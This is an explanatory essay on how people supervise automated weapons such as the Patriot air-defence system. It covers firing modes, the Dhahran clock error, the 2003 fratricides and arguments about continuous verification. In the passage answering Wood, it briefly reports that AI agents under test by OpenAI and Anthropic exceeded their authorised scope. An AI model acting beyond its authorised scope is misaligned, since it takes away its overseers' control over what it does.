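# Human Oversight of Automated Military Systems: Keeping Operators Vigilant About What Machines Are Intended to Do

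## What it means to supervise an automated weapon

Human oversight of automated military systems means directing, watching and, when necessary, stopping machines that find, classify, recommend or attack targets. These machines range from air-defence batteries that can launch missiles with no further human command to software that proposes targets to headquarters staff. Researchers call the human role supervisory control. The machine runs the task, and a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes when needed.

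The concept goes back to the 1960s. Patriot, the U.S. Army's main air and missile defence system, is a well-documented example. The Army fielded it in January 1984 with an automatic firing mode. According to CSIS's *Patriot*, a reference page from a Washington research institute, 18 countries operate the system.

### One engagement, from radar to intercept

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a power plant, an antenna mast, up to eight launchers and a truck-mounted shelter called the engagement control station. During a battle, only the shelter is occupied, by a crew of three soldiers. A tactical control officer identifies targets and decides on engagements, an assistant fires the missiles and helps assess what the radar detects, and a third soldier operates the communications. In a theatre of war, they typically serve for 12 to 24 hours at a stretch, according to *Enhancing Training of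 Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019), an Army-sponsored study that included interviews with 29 Patriot soldiers.

A Patriot crew influences what the system will do before any target appears. The U.S. Army's 1997 field manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* describes how the crew loads the computer with the terrain that blocks the radar, the areas to watch, the order of priorities and the launch zones. The operators also set a weapons control status. Under "weapons hold" the battery fires only in self-defence or on a formal order. Under "weapons tight" it fires only at targets identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" it may fire at anything not positively identified as a friend. An unidentified aircraft is therefore a permitted target under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight".

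The machine does almost all the detection. The radar steers its beam electronically, and the weapons control computer directs each of the radar's actions. When the radar picks up an object, the computer follows it as a "track", which appears as a symbol on the officer's and the assistant's screens.

The computer then classifies the track as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on a radar's own emissions). The operators add information that the radar lacks, such as intelligence reports and the wider air picture from higher headquarters. For a ballistic missile, the officer also checks where the computer predicts it will land.

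Identification means establishing whose object it is. The battery sends a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe, and a friendly aircraft should reply. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) lists six possible labels: friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile. The process runs automatically or manually, depending on the identification mode. An operator can repeat the query, look at the track's flight history, assign a different identity or drop the track. Friendly aircraft sometimes fail to answer, so silence does not prove that an aircraft is hostile. According to a UK government summary, a British Tornado gave no reply in March 2003, and a Patriot crew mistook it for an anti-radiation missile and shot it down.

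Next the computer works out which tracks are hostile and threatening, and in what order the battery should engage them. It displays the result to the operators. The decision to fire comes next, and works differently in each of Patriot's two modes.

Once someone or something has ordered a launch, the machine takes over again. The computer sends guidance data to a launcher, the launcher runs its countdown, and the radar picks up the missile in flight and steers it. In the version the 1987 manual describes, the radar illuminates the target as the missile closes in. The missile relays data from the reflected signal, the computer calculates corrections, and the radar transmits them to the missile until the intercept. No person guides the missile, and the operators can only destroy it before it arrives.

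*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a course presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives rough times for the steps before a Patriot launch: 20 seconds to detect an enemy launch, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify and identify the target, and another 20 to select a launcher and load the data, for a total of 50 to 100 seconds. It estimates that an Iraqi Al Samoud missile was in the air for three to four minutes, and Patriot's own missile needs part of that time to reach it. In *Patriot Missile Soldiers maintain, train to isolate air threats*, a Patriot officer whom White interviewed for the U.S. Air Force spoke of "as little as 30 seconds" to decide whether to engage. Both sources give rough figures, and the officer's is only the shortest time a crew might have.

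### Approval and veto

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes four stages in Patriot's decision cycle: observe, orient, decide and act. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had by then worked on the system for more than 35 years. He writes that its semi-automatic and automatic modes differ at the decide stage. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if a human operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. Bertuccelli calls these management by consent and management by exception, respectively.

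Suppose the computer has labelled a track as an incoming missile, and the officer suspects it may be a friendly aircraft but cannot tell. In semi-automatic mode, the battery does not fire while the officer looks for more evidence, though a real missile may get through in the meantime. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless the officer notices the track, doubts the label, and intervenes in time, so an operator who is distracted, confused or slow has in effect approved the launch.

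The console offers three forms of this veto against an individual target, and the 1997 manual distinguishes them carefully:

- ENGAGE HOLD forbids any automatic launch against the target.
- CEASE FIRE stops the engagement but sends no destruct command to missiles already in the air.
- HOLD FIRE stops the engagement and also destroys any missile on its way to the target.

So an operator who realises the mistake after launch can still act by pressing HOLD FIRE, rather than CEASE FIRE, while the missile is in flight. Operators can also put the launchers on standby, which prevents them from firing at anything.

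These controls can only stop an engagement, not adjust it, which is Hawley's main complaint about the design. He calls the automatic feature "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", with few points at which an operator can influence the engagement logic while it runs. He traces the problem to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the company had adapted Patriot's logic from it. Safeguard had little else to hit by mistake at that altitude, and commanders would have accepted very high risks. Patriot works in lower and far more crowded air. The Army first told units not to use the automatic mode at all, and changed that guidance only when Iraq began firing ballistic missiles in the Gulf War of 1991.

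### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually describe these arrangements by the person's place in a control loop. A person is *in the loop* when the machine waits for approval, as Patriot does in semi-automatic mode. A person is *on the loop* when the machine acts unless someone stops it, as Patriot does in automatic mode. A person is *out of the loop* when the machine acts and nobody can intervene.

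Definitions of supervisory control vary slightly. Thomas Sheridan, who originated the term, applied it to everything between fully manual and fully automatic operation, which would include both of Patriot's modes. Hawley uses it more narrowly, as another name for being on the loop, as do Boardman and McNeish, two scientists at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. The narrower sense is more useful here because the hard problems begin when the machine no longer waits for human approval before acting.

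Even a person in the loop sees a situation that the machine has already processed. In semi-automatic mode, the computer finds the target, measures its path and ranks it among the threats before the officer presses the engage button. The officer's approval is real, but much of its quality depends on that earlier work.

Boardman and McNeish warn that the image of a loop oversimplifies human control, and they draw on NATO research that breaks such control into six conditions, each a matter of degree. The operator must be free to choose among the available courses of action, have some means of changing what the system does, and have time to use it. The operator must also adequately understand the situation, adequately understand the system, and be able to predict how the system will behave. A Patriot officer in automatic mode has a means of changing what the system does, since the override buttons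 are within reach. Whether the officer meets the other five conditions depends on the pace of the attack, the displays and the training.

Drzymala and colleagues define supervisory control in air defence as a set of capacities. Operators must first understand how the mission, the system's settings and their own duties fit together. They must then set the system up to suit the mission, read its data correctly, respond to it, and adapt when conditions change. By this definition, someone who can only press the override when told to has very little supervisory control.

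### Why armed forces automate

The most obvious reason to use the automatic mode, despite what it does to the human decision, is time. Hawley criticizes how the Army used the mode, but he accepts that engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for people to take part in directly, and that it requires more automation than the semi-automatic mode provides.

The problem is worse in a saturation attack, when an enemy sends more missiles at once than the defenders can handle one by one. A crew that insisted on approving each shot, or that kept interrupting the machine, could lose the battle through caution. Hawley counts this as a failure too, the opposite of trusting the machine too much. Patriot also saved people and equipment. According to the 1987 manual, a single Patriot radar did the work of nine radars in other systems.

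Information is another source of pressure. Boardman and McNeish point out that there can be too much data, or data too complex, for people to process, and that one person may have more machines to supervise than they can follow. This problem extends well beyond missile defence and is a large part of the case for software that doesn't fire weapons.

Such software is called a decision-support system. It recommends something, such as a target or a course of action, and a person decides. Patriot in semi-automatic mode can look similar because its computer ranks the targets and a person approves. But Patriot's computer controls the launchers, and one setting on the console removes the need for approval. A recommendation from a decision-support system has no physical effect until a person accepts it and passes it to a unit with a weapon.

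That makes the software safer in one respect, because an inattentive user causes a delay rather than a launch. But the person's approval is a safeguard only if he or she examines the recommendation. If staff accept hundreds of recommendations without looking, the software has much the same influence over who is attacked as it would in an automatic mode. Boardman and McNeish therefore treat human control as a question for military AI in general, and argue that many of the ideas developed for weapons also apply to other military systems that use AI.

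### Who supervises, and when

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, an essay based on a three-part series in a law journal, describes human control as a series of judgments that different people make over a weapon's whole life. It argues that the usual focus on the operator in public debate is a mistake, and suggests that operators in some ways have the least control of anyone involved.

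Designers act first, choosing the software's structure, its training data if it learns from data, and what the operator's screen will show. Patriot's designers also made its automatic mode all or nothing, which no crew could later undo.

Testers then establish what the system does before anyone relies on it. Boardman and McNeish want them to assess the human role as well as the machinery, across the full range of intended uses. One example they give of a requirement that a project could test against is that the system must give a trained person sufficient time to understand the situation, decide and act. They put "sufficient" in square brackets for each project to replace with something measurable.

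Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, where, for how long and against which kinds of target. They make many of the decisions that appear to be the operator's. Patriot crews, for example, follow their unit's standing procedures when they select automatic or semi-automatic mode. Hawley writes that by 2017 American batteries also needed an Air Force authority's permission to fire, but that there is often too little time to obtain it when the target is a ballistic missile.

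Operators guide the system, observe it and stop an engagement that is going wrong. According to the essay, they may fail at this because of fatigue, excessive faith in the machine or interfaces that hide uncertainty, among other reasons. Live supervision is sometimes impossible because an enemy has jammed the communications or the weapon must react too fast. Boardman and McNeish conclude that control in such cases may have to come beforehand, through limits on where the weapon operates, for how long and how it behaves.

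The Patriot sequence largely supports this argument, since other people have already settled most of what can happen to a track by the time it appears on the screen. But the argument is limited, because designers, testers and commanders judge kinds of targets and expected conditions, and the essay concedes that no testing can predict every outcome. The crew in the shelter may be the only people able to notice that a particular track does not fit those expectations.

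The crew's observations can also lead to later changes in the system. Boardman and McNeish include a debriefing after each mission, in which units review whether the system is working as intended and whether people are using it as intended. They consider this review especially important just after a system enters service, and whenever engineers retrain its software or a force takes it somewhere new.

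## What a machine is intended to do, and how that is checked

To judge after a mission whether its system worked as intended, a unit must first establish what was intended. A system's intended function combines the designers' written specification of what it must do with the commander's purpose in a particular operation, such as protecting one air base from missiles while friendly aircraft come and go. The law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fire) limit what anyone may do with the system, whatever its designers or commanders wanted.

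What a system's design and rules allow usually matches what its commanders intend, but the two conflicted twice in Iraq in 2003. According to Hawley, an officer directing several Patriot batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode and the computer was showing a false missile track, so the first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed a U.S. Navy F/A-18. The system worked as designed, but the officer had not intended a launch. Earlier, a Patriot crew had shot down a British Tornado, killing two allied airmen, while acting within rules of engagement that allowed self-defence against anti-radiation missiles.

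Rules can also change while the machine stays the same. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Software that had complied with the rules a few days before could now break them without behaving any differently. Engineers can check a specification years in advance, but the purpose and the rules are not final until an operation begins.

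### Verification and validation

Verification means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets its specified requirements. This is the standard definition, given in *System Verification* in SEBoK, an online reference for systems engineers. NASA writes each requirement as a statement of what the product "shall" do, and a test, analysis, inspection or demonstration must prove that the product does it.

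NASA defines validation as showing that a product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm summarized the difference between verification and validation in two questions, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes: "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. In the phrase "continuous verification," the word refers more broadly to a duty that includes both checks and continues after the system enters service.

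A machine can pass verification and still fail validation, because verification compares the machine with a document. If the document omits something that users need, the tests will not cover it.

Accurate data is not always enough to tell operators what an aircraft is doing. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The official investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had supplied accurate data, which showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Ding's *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, points out that the display had no indicator for the rate at which altitude was changing. Operators had to compare readings taken at different times and work out the difference in their heads or on paper, in the middle of a fight. An engineer on the project had argued unsuccessfully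 for such an indicator in the 1970s. Investigators also blamed stress, and later studies point to a confusing change in the aircraft's track number, so the missing indicator is at most part of the explanation.

Validation is also hard, because nobody can fully reproduce a war beforehand. In the Aegis sea trials, for instance, crews could predict the area threats would come from and roughly when to expect them.

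### Brittleness, and models that learn from data

Engineers call a machine brittle if it tends to fail in unusual or ambiguous situations that nobody built or tested it for. An ordinary unreliable machine, such as a worn radio, fails now and then in all sorts of conditions, and its users learn to allow for it. A brittle classifier can be right for months and then be wrong every time a certain kind of case comes up, so a long record of success in familiar conditions is weak evidence of how it will perform in unfamiliar ones. Hawley attributes this to algorithms treating cases as black and white, which leaves operators to judge the ambiguous ones, if they have the time and expertise.

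When people have written the rules, engineers can read them to look for these cases. For example, a rule might label a track as an anti-radiation missile if it exceeds a certain speed and dives more steeply than a certain angle. An engineer can ask whether a friendly jet coming in to land might ever do both, and change the rule if so.

A learned model contains no such rule. Its developers collect labelled examples, such as radar tracks of known aircraft and missiles, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs match the labels. The model still produces an answer for a track unlike any of the examples, but nobody decided what that answer should be. According to the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), one challenge for testers is that opaque software and AI components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios.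 More data helps only up to a point. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, who argues that the battlefield will always vary more than the data developers use to build and verify a system.

Developers can still specify a good deal about a learned model:

- **Operating conditions.** They can list the sensors, weather, terrain and kinds of target for which they have evidence. Outside that list, an operator has little reason to rely on the output.
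- **Error rates.** Each kind of mistake needs its own figure, since mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile and overlooking a real missile have different costs. Low rates take a lot of data to establish. To be 95 percent confident that a model mislabels fewer than one aircraft in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 independent trials with no such error, because a model that erred exactly that often would get through 30,000 trials cleanly only about 5 percent of the time. Even then, the figure applies only to conditions like those of the trials.
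- **Limits on action.** Ordinary written code can block a launch outside a set area, or one that no person has approved, regardless of what the model outputs. Engineers can verify that code in the usual way.

Training slides from CSIAC (2025), a U.S. Defense Department information centre, tell testers that evaluation will have to go beyond the conditions they tested and describe an AI system's capabilities, limitations and risks.

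Written code is easier to inspect than a learned model, but someone still has to check it against how people use the system. The best-documented Patriot failure, for example, came from a few lines of conventional arithmetic.

### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a U.S. Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit protecting the nearby air base, never engaged the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the U.S. General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, traces the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

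When the radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where the object should appear next. It then processed only the radar returns from the range gate, a window around that point. If the object appeared inside the window, the computer confirmed it as a Scud and kept tracking it. The prediction depended on the object's velocity and the time of the last detection, so an error in time moved the window.

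GAO gives the size of the computer's registers, the small stores that hold numbers during a calculation, but not the binary digits. The University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*, a teaching page by the mathematician Douglas Arnold, supplies them. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the system started. After 100 hours the count was 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000.
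2. To convert the count to seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has no exact finite form. It runs 0.000110011001100… without end, much as one third does in decimal.
3. The registers held only 24 bits, so the computer used 0.00011001100110011001100 and dropped the rest. That value is too small by about 0.0000000954.
4. Over 3,600,000 counts, the shortfall came to 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954, or about 0.34 seconds.
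5. A Scud travelling at 1,676 metres per second covers about 575 metres in that time.

GAO gives the shift as 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, faster than the 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,680 metres per second) it gives for a Scud elsewhere. The discrepancy doesn't affect the outcome. Israeli forces had measured a shift of 20 percent of the range gate after 8 hours, and the Army office responsible for Patriot's software told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. Since the error grew in proportion to running time, the limit was 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. The last column below extends the Israeli measurement in the same way.

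| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) | Shift as a share of the range gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (July 1992), the computer scientist Skeel pointed out a gap in this explanation. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so if the recorded times of both pulses are wrong by the same amount, subtracting one from the other removes the error. For two pulses one second apart, the difference between their timing errors would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves less than two millimetres.

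According to Skeel, a wartime improvement stopped the timing errors from cancelling out. Programmers had added a more accurate conversion routine to help Patriot cope with fast ballistic missiles. It belonged in about half a dozen places in the program, but they did not put it in all of them. The computer therefore subtracted a time with the old error from a time without it, leaving the full error of 0.34 seconds. Skeel does not name his source, and GAO does not mention this account, but it explains how such a small rounding error could matter.

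The running time was a problem because the designers had expected Patriot to stay in one place for only a few hours, to avoid detection. They built it for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. After four hours, even an error that did not cancel would have moved the window by only about nine metres for a target at that speed. In the Gulf, the batteries sat in fixed positions for days and faced missiles flying at about Mach 5.

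The Army received the Israeli measurements on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots, while American commanders had refused to because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. Army officials thought the Israeli case was atypical and assumed that other users did not run their batteries for 8 hours at a stretch. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but they had not used the Israeli data to work out how many hours was too long, and the warning gave no number. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

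Ding writes that technical specialists knew of the flaw and had a patch, but the upgrade did not get priority because they discounted the possibility that operators would leave the computer running so long without a restart. Army officials told GAO that the delay came from arranging transport in wartime, which is compatible with Ding's account. *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), a student paper that reconstructs the incident from earlier accounts, reports that the software tapes reached Riyadh on 24 February but did not travel with the highest delivery priority.

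Dhahran was primarily a failure of validation, because a battery could meet a specification for a few hours' use and still be unfit to guard an air base around the clock. If Skeel is right, it was also a failure of verification, because checking every place that needed the new routine would have shown where it was missing.

### From Safeguard to Patriot

Patriot's automatic mode raises the same difficulty on a larger scale because, in Hawley's account, a whole function came from another system, Safeguard. The United States deployed Safeguard briefly before giving it up under an arms-control treaty with the Soviet Union. Once authorised to start, Safeguard's computer controlled most of the battle, which suited a defence against the first wave of a nuclear attack. Hawley writes that Patriot's designers included a similar mode because it was available and because some Cold War situations might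 have called for it.

Hawley's only evidence for that origin is the engineer's remark, but the case against the automatic mode does not depend on it. Studies he worked on before 1984 had already supported the view that the mode was too brittle to use against ordinary aircraft in Patriot's more crowded airspace.

The mode proved useful against Scuds in 1991, and the Army took it to Iraq in 2003 expecting heavy missile attacks. According to the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body cited by Brookings, the first 30 days brought nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have countered and 41,000 aircraft sorties. As an illustration, if the computer had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four missiles that did not exist. If each real attack produced one warning, nearly a third of the warnings would have been false. With no friendly aircraft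 in range, the same error rate would have produced no such false warnings.

The Army has since narrowed the conditions for automatic fire. According to Brookings, the Army's manual now requires crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles manually, to reduce the risk of fratricide. Crews may still use the automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and usually do. The restriction is sensible, but it depends on the computer labelling the target correctly, and the computer had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile.

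### What an operator must know to notice a departure

An operator can notice that a system has departed from its intended function only if they know what it should be doing in the present operation. They need to know the commander's purpose, the rules in force and the machine's current settings. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready in 2003 knew his own purpose but, by Hawley's account, either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode.

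The operator must also know the evidence behind the machine's output. The word "missile" on a screen is a conclusion, and an officer can question it only with the speed, flight path and identification replies that support it. Since 2003 the Army has taught trainees to query the system to confirm or reject its labels. An empty screen is also a reason to suspect the machine when operators are expecting a missile. According to Saǧlam, Alpha Battery's computer treated the Scud as a false detection and showed its operators nothing, although they were expecting a missile because another unit had tracked it on its way to Dhahran.

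Finally, the operator must know the conditions in which the system is known to fail. No list of these will be complete, so Hawley wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it more closely. But knowledge of a limit is useful only if the crew receives it in a form they can act on. Alpha Battery's soldiers could not tell from the phrase "very long run times" that they had passed the limit days earlier. They could have followed an instruction to restart the computer every few hours, which would have taken 60 to 90 seconds each time.

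## The argument for continuous verification

Three decades before the missile hit Dhahran, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), described the general danger that a machine can work faster than the people responsible for it can understand what it is doing. He wanted to refute the assumption that people always control a machine they have built because they can interrupt it or change its instructions whenever they like.

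His main evidence was a program that played checkers. It used the record of past games to adjust the weight it gave to factors such as captured pieces and freedom of movement. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat its programmer. The programmer could in principle work out why it chose a given move, but a fast machine may finish its task before anyone understands its method, and by then criticism is of little use.

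Wiener also saw that an off switch is not enough, because a supervisor may be able to stop a machine without knowing that it needs stopping. He compared the problem to ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles work but the patient cannot stand because the body gives no sense of its own position. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

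Norbert Wiener expected armed forces to use learning machines in a "push-button war". Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because humanity would probably not survive enough real wars of that kind to train it. If the rules for winning a game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points. So people who cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it has started must be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

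That warning concerns machines that nobody can stop in time, but people can stop many military systems at least some of the time and can change nearly all of them between uses. The case for continuous verification is that this ability brings a duty to keep checking.

### The premises

Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Machines in use can depart from what people intended.
2. Testing before use cannot find every departure.
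3. Software, adversaries, settings and users change after a force fields a machine.
4. Errors in the use of force are grave and often irreversible, and people remain answerable for them.
5. People can detect and correct departures in time.

Therefore those who create such machines and those who use them must keep verifying that the machines do what people intended.

The first three premises imply that a fielded machine will probably have undiscovered faults. The fourth explains why that matters. The fifth is necessary because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.

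The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that checking prevents more harm than it causes. A Patriot crew that paused every launch to investigate would let missiles through. So "continuous" sensibly means that someone is always responsible for checking and does as much of it as the stakes and the time allow, not that someone examines everything all the time.

### Why creators and users each have their own duty

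The creators of a military system include its designers, programmers and testers, and the officials who buy it. They can inspect the software, repeat the tests, change the design, and collect reports from every unit that has the system. They have a duty to keep testing after release, to use those reports to find and correct faults, and to tell users about the system's limits in terms that users can act on.

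Hawley thinks the American way of buying weapons makes this difficult. Officials fix detailed requirements at the start, and the project then moves through development, testing and fielding in a sequence he calls the "irreversible waterfall", because information flows only one way. Most of the serious evaluation happens just before formal reviews, when the design is nearly complete and engineers can change little. Programme offices mainly track schedule and funding, and rarely have the time or money to redesign. As a result, creators can discover a fault and still field the system with it.

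The users are the commanders and operators, who know the purpose of the operation, the rules in force and what is around them that day. Their duty is to check the settings against that purpose, question outputs that do not fit, stop the machine when they must, and report what they saw. Hawley advises the first users of any automated system to expect a period of debugging and calibration. He adds that they often have to work out for themselves how to use it, because developers fail to foresee the problems it will cause in the field.

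Operators and programmers cannot do each other's checking. A battery commander in the field has no way to inspect source code, and a programmer cannot know that friendly aircraft began using a new route this morning. At Dhahran, the Army's software office knew about the clock error and the soldiers knew how long their battery had been running, but nobody put these facts together in time.

### Departures, tests and changes

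The first premise faces a philosophical objection. Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, argues in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* that machines do not make decisions but execute programs. He imagines a smart thermostat that keeps an office comfortable for its owner by sensing how warm he feels. When the owner wears a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the room, and a visitor with a medical condition may fall ill. In Wood's view, the thermostat was under the owner's control throughout, and the owner forgot to allow for his guest. One could conclude that machines never depart from their instructions and that people fail to ask for what they want.

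Even if that is right, it changes little, because a machine's intended function includes the commander's purpose as well as its program. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler's book chapter on military command, describes an algorithm that learned in cities to flag certain behaviour as hostile, when the same behaviour in the countryside may be ordinary civilian life. Filler attributes the failure to the person who relied on the machine's certification, not to the machine. Someone still has to notice that it is flagging civilians. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and Anthropic, in a disclosure that Anadolu Agency reported, acknowledged that AI agents under test had exceeded their authorised scope.

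A sceptic about the second premise could accept that testers will miss some faults but argue that they only need to limit the damage. Some limits are easy to confirm. Wood points out that a weapon with a range of five miles will not attack a city fifty miles away, and that one carrying a single grenade cannot bring down a large building. These limits are valuable, and they hold whatever the software does. But within its five miles the weapon still has to tell one object from another, and testers struggle to cover this.

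Hawley reports that trials of Patriot's software upgrades still produced incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events did not follow the plan and operators met situations they had never seen. The trials revealed these problems because somebody departed from the plan, and no set of trials can include every departure. Hawley thinks specialists in human performance can predict very well what kinds of errors will occur, but only poorly when they will occur and how many there will be.

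His own experience complicates the argument, though. In 1992 he wrote a working paper on the risks of automating air defence. Twelve years later, a warrant officer who had helped investigate the shootdowns told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. In that case the Army needed to act on the warning it already had, rather than do more testing to discover the danger. A duty to verify therefore achieves little unless it includes a duty to respond to the findings.

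Freezing the software, the remedy that the third premise suggests, would not keep a test result valid for as long as the system was in service, because the people who operate it also change. Wood excludes weapons that learn during use, and a force could also refuse software updates, but neither measure would prevent changes in the crew. According to Hawley, the Army reduced the experience and training of Patriot crews after the Gulf War, while the apparent success of 1991 encouraged it to trust the automatic mode. The system of people and machine that went to Iraq in 2003 would therefore have been different from the earlier one even if nobody had touched the software.

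Scheduled retesting would catch many such changes and takes less effort than constant attention. But an enemy can change tactics between tests, and someone has to notice the change before anyone can decide to test again. Wiener thought that the techniques of push-button war would change so fast that, by the time anyone had enough experience to program a machine, that experience would be out of date.

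### Answering for errors

Almost everyone agrees that errors in the use of force are grave. The dispute about the fourth premise is over whether anyone can fairly be held responsible for them. Critics say that if an opaque system picks the wrong target for reasons nobody could have foreseen, there may be no one to hold responsible.

Filler rejects this with an example from the U.S. Navy. If a crew negligently causes a collision while the captain is asleep, the Navy relieves the captain, whose job was to build a crew that could act responsibly without constant supervision. He argues that handing a task to a machine likewise delegates the execution but not the responsibility. He also distinguishes traceability from accountability. A record of how a system reached its output helps investigators, but a person must still answer for the result. He says a force must not use a system in a setting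 where it cannot reliably understand how the system will behave.

The analogy shows that an institution can hold people answerable for events they did not witness, but it gives less support to the claim that doing so is fair. A captain can train and question the officers on watch, while a battery commander may have had no say in the software and no way to question it.

In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, proposes a more precise way to assign responsibility. Military justice already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and he would extend those distinctions to everyone in the chain. An engineer who ignored a known failure would bear more responsibility than one who followed established protocols in good faith. An official who bought a system without proper evaluation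 would be held responsible for that decision.

The seriousness of the stakes is also a reason to avoid too much caution. Filler argues that commanders do not avoid moral responsibility by refusing AI. If a rigorously constrained system would spare civilians and they choose a slower or less discriminating human process because it is more familiar, they accept avoidable harm. So verification has to count missed threats and delays as well as wrongful attacks, because otherwise it would favour a machine that never fired.

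### Whether people can intervene in time

The fifth premise is the weakest. Hawley writes that, in many respects, reliable supervisory control over a complex automated system is "an unreasonable performance expectation". It requires an operator to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens and to keep track of the whole situation in case something does. He considers people very poor at both and says he no longer knows what adequate training for the job would be.

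Hawley thinks today's machines are too brittle to leave alone, so he does not conclude that armed forces should remove the operator. He describes the result as a "dangerous middle ground", in which the machine needs a supervisor who often cannot do the job. If operators could never catch a machine departing from what it is intended to do, the argument for continuous verification would fail, because it would impose a duty that nobody could perform.

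But how much time people have depends on the kind of departure. When the computer mislabels a single track, the crew may have only seconds. The Army had two weeks to act on the error in Patriot's clock, and nearly two decades to deal with the mismatch between the automatic mode and crowded airspace. Hawley's pessimism applies fully only to the mislabeled track. His claim is also an expert's judgement from long experience with one family of weapons, and he gives no figure for how often crews catch errors. It is a strong reason not to rely on the operator as the main safeguard, but a much weaker reason to think that people cannot check these systems at all.

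### Control exercised beforehand

If live supervision is so difficult, perhaps people should exercise control before the machine starts. Wood develops this view most fully. He defends weapons that select and attack targets with nobody able to intervene. He calls these weapons "off-the-loop", and they correspond to the out-of-the-loop arrangement described earlier.

Wood's opponents hold that a weapon must be under meaningful human control, a contested standard for how far people must understand, direct and answer for a use of force. Some campaign groups take this to mean that a person must control each attack. Wood calls that a ban in disguise. Such a requirement would prohibit some anti-missile defences that forces have used for decades and that few people object to. It might also prohibit ordinary weapons that split into several warheads, because nobody can foresee the exact conditions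 in which each warhead will strike.

He prefers control through limits that people set beforehand. His example is an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, engine sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A commander who knows this can keep it away from construction sites and farmland, or use it only at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be out. The commander also chooses the target profile that the sensor readings must match. Each of these limits rules out some of the ways the weapon could go wrong.

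Wood borrows two terms from Sean Welsh. The "policy loop" is where people define the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop" is where the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks that control over the policy loop is what matters. An artillery crew firing at long range or a soldier laying an anti-tank mine has no control over the final moment either.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven go further and require a system to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. They doubt that autonomous weapons can. Wood replies that international law does not require this of any weapon. A grenade cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, so a soldier who throws one into a building must consider who is inside.

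This is a good argument about responsibility, because a commander who chose the place, the hour and the target profile clearly answers for the attack. But it doesn't show that the attack will hit what the commander intended. Wood himself says that someone who fires blindly into the air has control of the gun and is using it in a criminally negligent way. By the same reasoning, a commander could have full control, in Wood's sense, over a weapon that destroys a combine harvester.

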